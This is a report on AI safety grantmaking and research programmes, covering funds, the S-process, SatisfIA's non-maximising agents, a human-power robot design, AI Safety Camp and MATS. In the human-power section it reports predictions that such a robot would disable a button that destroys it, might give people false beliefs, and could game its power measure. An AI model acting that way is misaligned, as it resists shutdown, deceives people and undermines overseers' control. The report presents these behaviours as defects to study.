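Open applications matter for unusual research. EA Funds notes that in much early funding, funders decide what ought to exist and then look for someone to build it, which works only for ideas they have already had. It expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for.

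Unlike the LTFF, the Transformative AI Fund is run by full-time staff. Its head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and worked on AI in venture capital and finance. EA Funds wants to hire a colleague who knows the field well enough to have independent views. Parikh is advising the new fund but has argued that full-time grantmakers rarely learn the field deeply enough to back low-status ideas. The fund will therefore probably answer applicants faster than the LTFF but be worse at spotting good ideas that most researchers dismiss, unless it takes advice from people who do the research.

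EA Funds has promised quarterly reports with representative explanations of what it funded and why, with the first before the end of 2026. Reasons for refusals would be even more useful for judging whether the fund is open to unusual research.

### How one enthusiast can fund a project

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, keeps more of the LTFF's reliance on people with other jobs. It uses the S-process, which Habryka and others had developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and used to distribute more than $100 million.

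According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an algorithm lets the evaluators take turns once they have valued each extra dollar and the funders have chosen which evaluators to follow. At each turn, some of the money goes to whatever that evaluator currently values most.

In this hypothetical example, a funder gives each of three evaluators $100,000 to allocate among three projects that have applied. The numbers below show how much each evaluator values an extra dollar for each project, up to the amount the project requested. Extra dollars beyond that amount are worth nothing.

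| Evaluator | Quantilizer experiment, asks for $60,000 | Interpretability team, asks for $150,000 | Training programme, asks for $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Chloe | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The evaluators take turns allocating $20,000 at a time. Ana uses her first three turns to fund the quantilizer experiment in full, then gives her remaining $40,000 to the interpretability team. Ben gives all his money to the interpretability team, and Chloe gives all hers to the training programme. The experiment ends up with $60,000, the interpretability team with $140,000 and the training programme with $100,000.

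A committee that ranked the projects by average score would have given the experiment nothing. The experiment averaged 4, compared with about 7.3 for the interpretability team and 5.7 for the training programme, and those two would have used up the whole $300,000. Under the S-process, two evaluators who think a project is nearly worthless can't stop a third from funding it.

The funder can stop it, though. If the funder entrusts only $20,000 to Ana, the experiment gets only $20,000. So an unorthodox project needs one enthusiastic evaluator whom at least one funder trusts. This is much easier than convincing a majority, but ideas that no trusted person likes may still go unfunded.

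A corresponding weakness of the procedure is that projects with a single keen supporter will tend to be worse than that supporter thinks, unless the supporter knows something that the others don't. If seven evaluators judge a project with independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, the most favourable error will average about 1.35 standard deviations above zero. A funder who believes that weak research damages the whole field should worry about this more than one who thinks it only wastes money.

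### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons simplifies the procedure by asking evaluators and funders to rank their priorities. A funder can rank projects, evaluators or both. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the amount both are willing to give in proportion to their total budgets, and the funder willing to give more pays the rest. For example, if one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another, with half the budget, would give up to $150,000, the smaller funder pays a third of the first $100,000 and all of the last $50,000, or about $83,300. No funder or evaluator can block a grant that someone else wants to make.

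Habryka's tentative list of funders for the first round added up to about $24 million. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million. These are largely the same donors who already fund most AI safety work. But a researcher whom Coefficient Giving has refused can now get some of Moskovitz's money through an evaluator who doesn't work there.

The seven evaluators confirmed at the platform's launch included Habryka, Parikh, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Only Habryka or a participating funder can add others. Habryka also runs Lightcone, the company behind LessWrong. One reader of the LTFF's closing announcement pointed out that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money. The managers had addressed part of this conflict of interest by getting Lightcone to waive its fees on the LTFF's contribution,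 but the reader thought bias in choosing grants mattered more.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round shows why Habryka wanted to change the procedure. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes evaluating more than 200 applications in a process meant to take each evaluator 30 hours. That is about nine minutes per application, before any meetings. Mowshowitz consistently spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as long, and still felt he had far too little time. The applications had already passed a first filter, which normally required an endorsement from someone with a budget for quick grants.

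Lightcone Commons drops that filter and lets evaluators ignore applications outside their own areas. Mowshowitz plans to ignore them by default. An expert with time to read a strange proposal properly should judge it better than a generalist with nine minutes. But if a proposal falls into nobody's area, perhaps only the platform's screening team will read it seriously. This could happen to a proposal about non-maximising agents if no evaluator considers the topic part of their area.

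Some features could also make the evaluators' mistakes more alike. By default they can see each other's rankings, and in later rounds they will be able to read earlier comments on organisations that apply again. An early sceptic could put off all later evaluators, the same kind of cascade that the LTFF's managers had feared published refusals would cause. Evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money they direct, so they have a financial reason to appeal to funders. That could reward unusual taste if a funder wants it, or discourage it if most funders prefer safe choices.

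Evaluators were due to finish the first round by late October 2026. Lightcone Commons has since settled the grants and published a report on what it funded. Prospective funders can also see every application, including those that nobody supports, and nearly all of the evaluations. A donor giving away $100,000 a year could use this access to check whether the evaluators reject unusual proposals for specific technical reasons or merely agree that they look unpromising.

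## SatisfIA: a non-maximising research project run by volunteers

SatisfIA is the kind of small, speculative project that the LTFF existed to fund. Its members are part-time volunteers who design aspiration-based agents. They say that too few people work on agents that don't maximise. Their record shows how far such a project can get on very little money, and how hard it is for outsiders to learn whether funders ever turned it down.

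### From climate research to a volunteer team

Jobst Heitzig, who leads SatisfIA, is a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. According to *Jobst Heitzig*, a short first-person profile from the Future of Life Institute, Heitzig worked on climate and sustainability until 2023 and became frustrated that so much research had led to so little collective action. Heitzig thought one more researcher would make a bigger difference in AI safety, which also suited the mathematician's background in game theory, social choice and formal ethics.

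Heitzig and Clément Dumas began with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. They changed existing algorithms to make the agent aim for a target instead of the highest reward. As SatisfIA explained in 2024, they soon ran into problems that had more to do with the learning algorithms than with the targets they wanted to study. After discussions with other researchers, including comments from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Heitzig put learning aside and gave the agent a ready-made model of the world to plan with. Heitzig then adapted planning algorithms from an online textbook to work with targets, and this approach worked much better.

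*SatisfIA*, a call for volunteers at AI Safety Camp, still mostly described reinforcement learning. Its example was an AI butler asked to make 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C, within ten minutes and for at most a dollar, with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. The usual approach would be to have it make as much tea as possible, as fast and cheaply as possible.

In spring 2024 about a dozen people each worked on the project for a few hours a week. At four hours each, their combined time would be slightly more than one full-time job, and they had to use some of it to coordinate with each other. The team later grew to about fifteen people, working in groups of two or three, and included students, a software engineer and a video game developer.

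The project still produced a fair amount. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a series of forum posts that Heitzig (2024) began publishing in March, covers the motivation, the basic algorithm and possible safety measures. In August, Dima and colleagues published a version of the algorithm that handles several quantities at once, with proofs and code. Of the four authors, one was at the École normale supérieure in Paris, two were independent researchers and only Heitzig worked at the Potsdam institute.

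### Do too few people work on this?

The case for SatisfIA starts from the undefended assumption that very capable AI agents may be inevitable. The assumption hardly needs defending, because a funder who rejected it would have little reason to pay for any alignment research.

The team then argues that nobody may be able to write down an objective that is safe to maximise. There may be no moral truths that everyone could accept, and people have long argued about values without agreeing. Even a correct account of what is good might be too complicated for a computer to evaluate. If somebody did formalise it, it might still be impossible to check that an agent follows it.

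These are good reasons to doubt any objective meant to capture everything people value, but they are weaker against other approaches. In an assistance game, an AI system starts out unsure what a person wants and learns it from their behaviour, so nobody has to write the objective down. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this assumes people have a true utility function that a machine could identify. The problem of checking also applies to non-maximisers. SatisfIA's remedy is to hard-code the agent's decision rule instead of letting it emerge from training, but a developer could hard-code a maximiser too.

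If a safe objective might be impossible, as SatisfIA says, some researchers should look for alternatives. Heitzig has elsewhere made the stronger claim that human welfare cannot be formalised well enough, and concluded that we must try to prevent any powerful AI agent from optimising anything at all. The disagreements about values support the weaker claim much better than the stronger one.

The step from distrust of objectives to agents that don't maximise depends on targets being easier to get right. SatisfIA gives the example of a climate-management system that must keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. It could do both while making one continent poorer and another richer. Whoever sets the target has to anticipate that, just as whoever writes an objective does. The advantage of a target is that the agent can choose a gentler way of meeting it, provided somebody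 has told it what counts as gentle.

One critic argued online that the real danger comes from capable agents whose goals differ from ours, whether or not they maximise. Heitzig agreed that power would be useful for many other kinds of goals, but had not yet seen a formal argument that a non-maximising agent would seek it just as readily. Turner's theorem comes close to such an argument, since it covers rules that aim for an exact target, but it doesn't cover agents with a built-in bias towards ordinary behaviour. Heitzig describes giving up optimisation as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

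The SatisfIA team has the impression that too few researchers work on non-maximising agents, but gives no figures to support it. Whether the impression is accurate depends on which agents one includes, and the team includes only those with no utility function. The closest existing design the team knows of is the Decision Transformer, a neural network that picks actions to reach whatever total reward the user asks for.

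Dima and colleagues mention several other related approaches. Active inference agents try to bring about a chosen probability distribution of observations. An earlier reinforcement learning method steers several averages into an acceptable set, which is nearly the problem that SatisfIA solved by planning. Most research on Decision Transformers and active inference takes place outside the alignment field. The claim that this area is neglected is therefore plausible for research that uses such designs to make AI safer, but much less plausible for the underlying mathematics.

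It may also be right that few researchers work on this. MIRI's team had money to work on mild optimisation but drifted away from the whole agenda because its problems were so hard to define. SatisfIA got past that obstacle by defining precisely what it means to meet a target and proving that its algorithm does so. But choosing good targets and safety measures is harder, and more people might not have made faster progress on it. Overall, the argument gives a funder a decent reason to pay for some exploration, but doesn't show that a large programme would do more good than other alignment research.

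### What the project does not claim

The SatisfIA team insists that its agents are not satisficers, which it considers still vulnerable to Goodhart's law because they have an objective to increase. An aspiration-based butler asked for 100 to 150 ml of tea has no reason to make more.

Satisficers and aspiration-based agents overlap. Dima and colleagues note that if the acceptable range for a single quantity extends to the highest feasible value, their agent starts out as a kind of satisficer. It may not remain one, because the range can shrink during the task and end below the new maximum. In the profile for the Future of Life Institute, Heitzig describes the earlier work as "multi-criterion satisficing". A hurried reviewer could easily apply Armstrong's objection against satisficers to aspiration-based agents, which it fits much less well.

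The team writes about neglect and a shortage of researchers. Its introduction, project page and 2024 paper contain no accusations of groupthink against funders or senior researchers and no reports of unfair treatment, so people who present SatisfIA as a victim of groupthink are making that accusation themselves.

### What is known about its money

In a text last updated in April 2024, Heitzig wrote that the lab's AI safety work had "almost non-existent funding" and relied on a few interns and students writing their theses. When a reader suggested applying for grants, Heitzig replied that the team had applied to several sources and was waiting for answers. On its undated project page, SatisfIA said it was looking for funding. Neither Heitzig nor the team named a funder or an amount.

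Web searches turn up no grant to SatisfIA and no refusal, but this is weak evidence about what happened to its applications. A small grant may appear only in the funder's own list, or nowhere if the recipient asked for privacy, and funders seldom publish refusals. Heitzig now works on AI safety full-time, but public records don't show who pays for that. The applications may have failed, succeeded without publicity or come to nothing for some administrative reason. If funders did refuse, outsiders don't know whether they had good reasons.

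Other applicants have been more open. *Teleology, agential risks, and AI well-being*, a Manifund funding request for philosophical work on what makes something a genuine agent, reported a $12,500 grant linked to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for one term of reduced teaching. A second term went unfunded, which the evaluators suggested was only because of their budget. The LTFF turned the applicant down, and Open Philanthropy indicated that it wasn't emphasising theory-heavy research without experiments.

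This shows that a funder's general preference for experiments can count against a theoretical proposal before anyone has read the proofs, though none of it is evidence about SatisfIA. Such a preference doesn't imply that the funder considers the particular idea weak or that its staff all think alike.

### Help that cost little

Other kinds of support are easier to document. A laboratory for game theory at the Potsdam institute hosted the project, and the École normale supérieure collaborated on it. Volunteers came through AI Safety Camp and through SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors. AI Safety Camp invites people to suggest their own projects and choose their teams. This suits an unusual agenda, because the person leading it doesn't have to fit into a senior researcher's existing plans.

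Heitzig also discussed the work with several well-known researchers, including Russell and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant, and thanked them without claiming their endorsement. *GSAI Seminar October 2025* (Lummis, 2025) announced a talk by Heitzig in a series on AI systems with guaranteed safety properties.

The PIBBSS fellowship supported a more recent paper, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026). Jaime Ruiz-Serra of the University of Sydney led the research, and the other two supervised it. PIBBSS explicitly aims to diversify the field's technical research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has backed PIBBSS, so one of the field's central funders may have indirectly supported Heitzig's research, though this paper isn't about aspiration-based agents.

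Heitzig would hardly have found volunteers, audiences and advice if strict groupthink prevailed in the field. However, offering a seminar slot or a student's spare evening requires little commitment, and people who are happy to discuss an odd idea may still be unwilling to pay anyone a salary to pursue it. This help is therefore only weak evidence about how funders would have treated the project.

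Relying on volunteers may have kept SatisfIA from producing its most persuasive result. Heitzig planned to test in simulated environments whether maximising an imperfect measure leads to worse real outcomes than aiming for a target, and hoped to report the results within a year. The 2024 paper contains no such comparison. A sceptical funder would probably want this sort of evidence before paying for more theory, but producing it takes sustained work that people with a few hours a week struggle to do.

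### The turn to human power

In 2025 Heitzig published a very different proposal with Ram Potham, an independent researcher. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* describes a robot whose objective is to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The robot doesn't try to guess what anyone wants.

For each goal a person might have, the robot estimates the probability *p* that they would reach it if they tried. With the paper's preferred settings, the person's power in bits is

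*W* = log₂ *X*, where *X* is the sum of *p*² over all possible goals.

A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has *X* = 1 + 1 = 2, which is one bit of power. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, can reach any of four goals with probability 1/2, so *X* = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which is zero bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore rewards the robot for making outcomes reliable.

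The robot adds up 1/*X* for everyone and tries to keep this sum low, now and in the future. If two people have one bit each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Taking away one person's last choice raises that person's term from 1/2 to 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however powerful the other person becomes.

This protection can fail when other people gain enough options. If three people have one bit each, the sum is 1.5. Suppose the robot takes away one person's last choice and gives each of the other two five certain options. The sum falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, so the robot counts this as an improvement. A stronger aversion to inequality, which means replacing 1/*X* with 1/*X*^ξ for some ξ above 1, protects the last choice against gains to more people. Heitzig and Potham proved in 2026 that gains to *k* other people who start with one bit each cannot outweigh the loss of that choice if *k* is at most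 2^ξ − 1. For a million such people, ξ must be about 20.

The robot maximises this measure only "softly". It chooses every available action with some probability but favours the better ones. In the 2025 experiment, an action with twice the expected long-term loss of power was 2⁵ = 32 times less likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham chose this rule partly because their measure may omit important aspects of power, which a full maximiser could push to very bad levels. The abstract of Heitzig's talk in Lummis's seminar announcement also cites errors in the robot's model of the world.

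The robot is still a non-maximising design, and its decision rule is a form of mild optimisation. But it breaks a principle SatisfIA had adopted a year earlier, that nobody should allow an AI agent to maximise "any function of the state or trajectory of the world". Human power is such a function, and in this design more of it is always better. Optimising mildly doesn't remove the conflict, because SatisfIA wanted agents whose goals involve neither full nor partial maximisation of an objective.

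### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham worked out how the robot would behave in some simple situations. In one, the robot chooses how many options to offer a person who chooses less reliably when there are more of them. If the person's reliability is β, the best number is about *e*^β − 1. With β = 3 that is 19 options, and offering more would reduce the person's power.

In another situation, the person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time and the robot can ask for confirmation. In the 2026 version, the person's chance of getting what they want, with a small discount for delay, is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once and about 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation. A second confirmation lowers it to about 0.958 because the delays and extra mistakes outweigh the benefit, so the robot asks only once.

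Other predictions are less comforting. The robot would usually let people pause it, but would probably disable a button that destroys it, because people would then permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if this made them coordinate better. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it would occur only when it increases human power by their measure. Researchers who think people must always be able to shut an AI system down would call disabling the button a serious defect.

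The 2025 paper also includes a small experiment with one robot and one person in a grid of cells. The robot did not know the person's goal, which was behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that a robot trained on this objective can learn to help a person without being told what the person wants. But the grid was too simple to test the behaviours that look dangerous. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach.

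### Why the plan changed

In the profile for the Future of Life Institute, Heitzig mentions the move from satisficing to human disempowerment but gives no reason for it. There is no sign that a funder asked for the change or that a refusal of funding prompted it. The fellowship that supported the November 2026 paper came too late to have caused it.

The texts suggest some continuity. Heitzig had argued from the start that no agent, human or artificial, should acquire too much power. SatisfIA had also looked for safety measures that depend on a situation's structure rather than on human values, and the measure of human power is largely of this kind. An aspiration-based agent needs somebody to decide what "safe" means, so studying human power is a natural next step.

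That explains the interest in power but not the decision to maximise it, even softly. An approach closer to the original project would let the agent pursue some other task as long as human power doesn't fall. Heitzig and Potham mention this option in 2026 and note that every action available to the agent might violate the condition, leaving the problem with no solution. This is a technical reason to prefer an objective to a constraint, but they mention it only in passing and don't present it as the reason for the earlier change of direction.

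Whether backers persist with an idea is a useful test of it only if they had the means to continue. In MIRI's case they clearly did. In SatisfIA's case nobody can say, so Heitzig's change of direction is poor evidence either that aspiration-based agents are a bad idea or that a lack of money ended work on a good one.

### Where the work stood in late 2026

By November 2026, Heitzig's published work had moved on to the theory of human power. The August paper derives the measure of this power from explicit principles, including that a more equal distribution of power is better. Heitzig and Potham plan further work on estimating the measure in worlds too large for exact calculation, as any practical system would need to do.

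In the November paper, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this measure with two others from information theory. The first, called empowerment, is how much a person's actions could influence the world. It can be high even if the person can influence only things they don't care about. The second is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from watching what happens. Scrambling the keys on a keyboard stops a person from typing what they want, but it need not change this quantity, because each intended letter still produces a distinct result.

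The three measures are related. A high ability to reach goals guarantees that an observer can learn at least a certain amount about those goals, and empowerment limits how much the observer can learn. These relations held in all 50,000 simulated situations, but empowerment and the observer's measure agreed on which situation was best only 57.8 per cent of the time. A designer therefore can't safely replace one measure with another just because it is easier to compute.

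The paper also shows how little human labour this kind of theory now takes. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafted the text, derived the mathematics and wrote the code, while one author directed the work and revised the prose. A project like SatisfIA would now need fewer volunteers for its proofs than SatisfIA did in 2024, though it would still need people to decide which questions are worth asking.

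Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't present any of these measures as something an AI system could safely pursue by itself. They are preparing another paper on how a robot could game the human power measure by influencing which goals it counts. Under the formula, listing one easily reached goal under ten slightly different descriptions multiplies its contribution to *X* by ten, even though the person can't do anything new.

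## Mentorship programmes: AI Safety Camp and MATS

SatisfIA could recruit through AI Safety Camp because the camp lets people from outside the established research groups propose projects. Most newcomers to alignment research have no topic of their own when they arrive. They apply to a programme and spend their first months on a project offered by one of its mentors or project leads. The skills and references they gain often lead to jobs doing similar work. A programme can therefore influence which agendas grow by choosing who supervises. An agenda with no mentor gets no recruits from that programme, even if many applicants would have liked to work on it.

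### A camp that lets outsiders lead

AI Safety Camp held its first edition in 2018. Anyone with a project idea and some research experience could apply to lead a team in the 2026 edition, according to the camp's invitation. The organisers help successful applicants turn their ideas into plans, then publish the plans and open applications for team members. Each lead picks a team, which works online for three months at about ten hours a week.

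Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, chose most of the projects for 2024. The criteria were a reasonable plan, limited potential for harm and an account of how the project could reduce the risk from AI under some plausible set of assumptions, which Linsefors didn't have to agree with. Linsefors reasoned that the solution to alignment may well be something nobody has thought of yet, and that people will find it only if they can follow their own ideas.

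Most proposals passed this test. The organisers turned down a fifth of the proposals in Linsefors's stream and a third of those in co-organiser Remmelt Ellen's smaller stream on restricting AI development. In its funding case, AI Safety Camp listed too little selectivity as a way the programme could fail, and explained that its unpaid organisers "had to satisfice".

The result is a very mixed programme. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* page lists 27 public projects for 2026. The projects summarised in AI Safety Camp (2025) include a study of whether language models collude in simulated markets, a search for recurring circuits inside neural networks, a design for a market in computing permits, and recruitment for Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. One lead warned applicants about the proposal's "unusual style" and suggested that anyone who enjoyed it apply.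 Jobst Heitzig also led a project.

By early 2025, AI Safety Camp's alumni had, by its own count, taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded ten organisations. Projects that began at the camp had since received about $1.4 million in grants. These totals don't show what the same people would have done without the camp.

### How MATS chooses its mentors

MATS works from the top down. Its staff choose advisers, the advisers rate would-be mentors, and the mentors pick the participants, now called fellows. The fellows often choose their specific projects. MATS calls this a "chain of trust" and has described how it worked for the winter of 2024–25. Staff listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and recruited 12, from research non-profits, AI companies' safety teams, policy institutes and grantmakers. Eighty-seven people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS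 had room for 80.

The typical applicant got ratings from four advisers, who concentrated on people in their own fields. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. It also took some people rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected its sample of advisers was biased. In some neglected areas, staff gave special attention to ratings from advisers who specialised in them.

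These rules could help an unusual agenda a good deal. Suppose four advisers rate a mentor who wants to work on quantilizers. The one who knows the subject gives 9, and the others give 5, 4 and 4. The average is 5.5, which fails the ordinary standard, but the mentor can still be chosen for variety. If the other three give 3 each, the average falls to 4.5, and the mentor's chances depend on how much weight the staff put on the specialist's rating. An agenda that no adviser knows well has no specialist's rating to help it. All the advisers had experience in the community concerned with existential risk from AI, so an agenda from outside that community might easily lack a specialist.

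After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS decided to set up the advisory board and planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance". The following winter, it accepted a relatively small share of the applicants who worked on interpretability and a relatively large share of those who worked on evaluating or overseeing AI systems. MATS had noticed that it was herding and corrected for it, but the correction favoured other popular fields and did not obviously favour heterodox ones.

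At first, outsiders could not check whether the advisers were independent, because MATS kept their names private. One commenter complained that totals, such as the number of advisers from grantmaking organisations, were no substitute for names. MATS replied that anonymity produced more honest ratings, as in academic peer review, and that the integrity of the process depended on its own team and its main funders. It later published some of the advisers' names, which was a sensible compromise. However, its main funders included Open Philanthropy, so the field's largest funder was also partly responsible for the quality of the field's best-known training programme.

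Ryan Kidd of MATS has spoken openly about the power mentors have over admissions. In the discussion of *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), an audit of 17 training programmes by the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters, a commenter suggested that MATS admit one round of applicants partly at random to measure the programme's effects. Kidd replied that mentors are MATS's "main client": they volunteer their time, the best of them want only the strongest fellows, and MATS cannot make them take anyone they dislike. Kidd added that MATS still selects several mentors for diversity in each round, and uses their fellows' results and feedback when choosing the next set.

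### Who gets in

For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied to MATS and about 120, or roughly 5 per cent, got offers. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of five cohorts, describes three stages. A language model screened the applications first. MATS then used other automated scores to reduce the field to about 600. Those remaining applied to particular mentors' streams, and each stream ranked its own applicants. Before 2026, the streams had reviewed all their applicants themselves.

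The analysis also found that, in three cohorts, applications accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in the marks mentors later gave their fellows. A standard coding test predicted admission fairly well. When an admitted applicant was paired at random with a rejected one, the admitted applicant had the higher score in 70 to 78 per cent of pairs. But the test's correlation with later performance was about zero. This may be partly because applicants who did badly on the test and were rejected never received marks from mentors.

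References from AI safety organisations were more strongly linked to selection than any other type. They were only modestly linked to later performance, and most of that link disappeared after controlling for other information about the applicant. A reference from inside the field therefore seems to help people get in more than it helps mentors predict who will do well. This is some evidence that insiders have an unearned advantage, though mentors' marks are a narrow measure of performance and also come from insiders.

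Linsefors put the cost of AI Safety Camp at $600 to $3,000 per participant and guessed that MATS spent about $50,000, including stipends.

| | AI Safety Camp | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Who offers projects | Leads who apply with their own ideas | Mentors whom advisers have rated |
| Who picks participants | Project leads | Mentors, after central screening |
| Format | Online and part-time | In person and full-time |
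| Recent applications | 405 for 32 projects (2025) | About 2,200 for 120 offers (2026) |
| Share who got in | Between 50 and 60 per cent (2024) | About 5 per cent (2026) |
| Cost per participant | $600 to $3,000 | Perhaps $50,000 |

MATS fellows tend to go into the field's main organisations. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, fellows in one group of streams that share an application often end up at Anthropic, OpenAI or the non-profit Redwood Research. MATS also reported that, after the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors thought 41 per cent of the fellows they assessed could get a job offer from a safety team within a year, and 16 per cent could found a new organisation.

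### Has theory had a place?

Theory was prominent when MATS was small. SERI (2022), the Stanford group that ran an early round, named six mentors. They included John Wentworth, whose research is largely conceptual, and Stuart Armstrong, who had argued in 2011 that satisficers would want to become maximisers. A newcomer interested in non-maximising designs could have found a well-informed critic in Armstrong.

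By the winter of 2024–25, one of MATS's five tracks, "agency", covered agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems and learning human values. MATS defined the track as "modeling optimal agents", how they interact and how to align some of them with each other. Someone studying deliberately non-optimal agents could have argued for a place there, but would have disputed the definition's assumption of optimality. The 2026 programme had a track called Theory. None of these descriptions mentions or excludes satisficers, quantilizers or aspiration-based agents.

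The camp has the better record on this subject. Besides SatisfIA, it hosted a team that worked on soft optimisation. One critic of the camp had done related work, which the critic considered not quite good enough to publish, and thought the team's write-up was somewhat weaker than that. A team member replied that the team had been beginners working part-time and had learned a lot. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) also lists a paper on "soft maximin", a cautious way of choosing between several objectives. The camp gave these ideas people and a few months' work, but not the experienced supervision that might have made the results more convincing.

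### The appeal of January 2024

In January 2024, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors announced in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they were running the ninth edition without pay and could not afford to do so again. They needed $28,000 for even a minimal tenth edition. Five donors had offered $7,000 through Manifund, and another had given €5,000.

AI Safety Camp's funding trouble began when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in 2022. Earlier grants to the camp had come from FTX money, so the organisers froze $255,000 in case they had to return it. That was a year's salary for three people, one of whom had to leave. The camp still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but could spend it only on participants' stipends.

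Three of the field's main funders had chosen not to fill the gap. Oliver Habryka had assessed the camp for the LTFF and recommended against a grant. Habryka had also evaluated it for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and told the organisers that he was too busy to look at it properly and not very interested in most of the projects. The two refusals therefore largely reflected one person's opinion. In early 2023, Open Philanthropy turned down a short application for funding to replace the FTX money. Ellen had not applied to its regular programmes, which Ellen thought were meant for other kinds of work, such as university courses and support for "highly talented" young people.

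In the most popular comment on the appeal, Thomas Kwa put the chance that funders had declined for a good reason at more than 30 per cent, and asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp. Nobody had, but the discussion that followed came closer to such a case than anything funders had published.

### Objections to the research

Recent camps had come to depend more on their project leads, so Habryka evaluated the leads and was "unexcited" about almost all of them and their research directions. Habryka considered funding only the good teams, but there were too few. Habryka still thought well of the LTFF's grants to earlier camps, but found the newer leads markedly worse.

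Habryka was judging quality and had liked the programme before, so hostility to the camp itself can't explain his judgement. But he named no specific project or flaw, so outsiders can't check it. Weak projects were a good reason to refuse funding if the camp was meant to produce research, but if it was meant to train people, participants might learn a lot even from a project that achieved nothing.

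Kwa similarly argued that the best applicants now went to MATS and that the camp's recent output was poor. Only two of the papers on its list dated from 2022 or later, and neither had appeared at a top conference. Lucius Bushnaq, a former participant who had given the €5,000, replied that the whole list had only eight papers, starting from 2018, so the publication rate had hardly dropped. Linsefors added that most of the camp's value came from what participants did afterwards.

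In Linsefors's view, MATS could have made the camp unnecessary only if the most talented people were all that mattered *and* MATS never rejected any of them. The analysis of MATS's own applications supports Linsefors on the second point. So does an assessment of 60 junior researchers, cited by Thomas-Walters, in which a senior researcher had initially rated the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and "below average". Because selecting people is so hard, a cheap programme that admits people more readily will probably find some talented people whom MATS misses.

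But a low bar can also harm participants. The 2024 camp began with 130 participants in 26 projects, or five per project. At ten hours a week for three months, a bad project wastes about 650 hours of volunteers' time and may give five newcomers a poor idea of what alignment research is. Linsefors replied that participants are adults who can read a project plan and decide for themselves. That is fair, but newcomers are the least able to tell a promising plan from a confused one.

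### Objections to the organisers' views

Ellen believes that nobody can keep very advanced AI under control in the long run, and had shared essays by Forrest Landry arguing this. Kwa was 90 per cent sure the essays were "obvious crankery", and Paul Christiano had made a similar criticism of Landry's writing. Kwa worried that Ellen couldn't tell good research from bad, and insisted that this concerned Ellen's competence, not character, since some camp projects developed Landry's argument.

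Ellen admitted sharing some essays before they were clear enough, but thought readers were judging them on reputation. Anders Sandberg, a well-known researcher, had spent six hours discussing the argument. In Ellen's experience, write-ups get dismissive comments when the author is neither a friend nor a famous researcher, the reasoning is counterintuitive and the conclusion is unwelcome. Ellen thought authors could overcome two of these handicaps, but that Landry's work had all three. Groupthink might produce this pattern, but an argument that was simply wrong would be received the same way.

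One way to separate objections to Ellen's arguments from objections to Ellen's position is to look for critics who share the unwelcome conclusion. At least one such critic, a prospective donor, wrote on LessWrong during the next year's fundraiser that wanting to stop AI was reasonable, but that Ellen's arguments for it made no sense and were the main reason not to support the camp. A former participant did object to the position, criticising the activism itself.

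Most of the projects in Ellen's stream were about politics or advocacy, and Peter Barnett, another former participant, feared that careless campaigning would make people in AI safety look "crazy, uninformed, or careless". Ellen replied that each project had narrow limits. One helped artists to sue under existing law, for example, and another would assess possible messages to the US Congress without sending any. Barnett still thought the camp was probably good overall.

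These objections applied directly to four of the 26 projects. A funder who disliked those four could have paid for the rest, but the organisers worked together on everything and didn't want to raise money for separate factions. The quarrel over Ellen's views therefore also hurt people with uncontroversial technical projects.

Ellen also suspected that criticising Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had hurt the camp's chances of getting its funding. The head of the Open Philanthropy team that assessed the camp later denied that the leaders' involvement in protests had played any part in the decision not to fund it, but gave no other reason. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had made two grants, totalling $305,000, to a project that began at the camp and dealt with Landry's argument. Many in the field considered that argument worthless, and the grants are hard to reconcile with a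 field-wide ban on unwelcome conclusions.

### What happened to past participants

The organisers had commissioned an evaluation from Arb Research, which appeared the day before their appeal. For it, Holton and Yagudin traced 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Twenty-one had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. After excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, Holton and Yagudin found that eight of the 101 (7.9 per cent) had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

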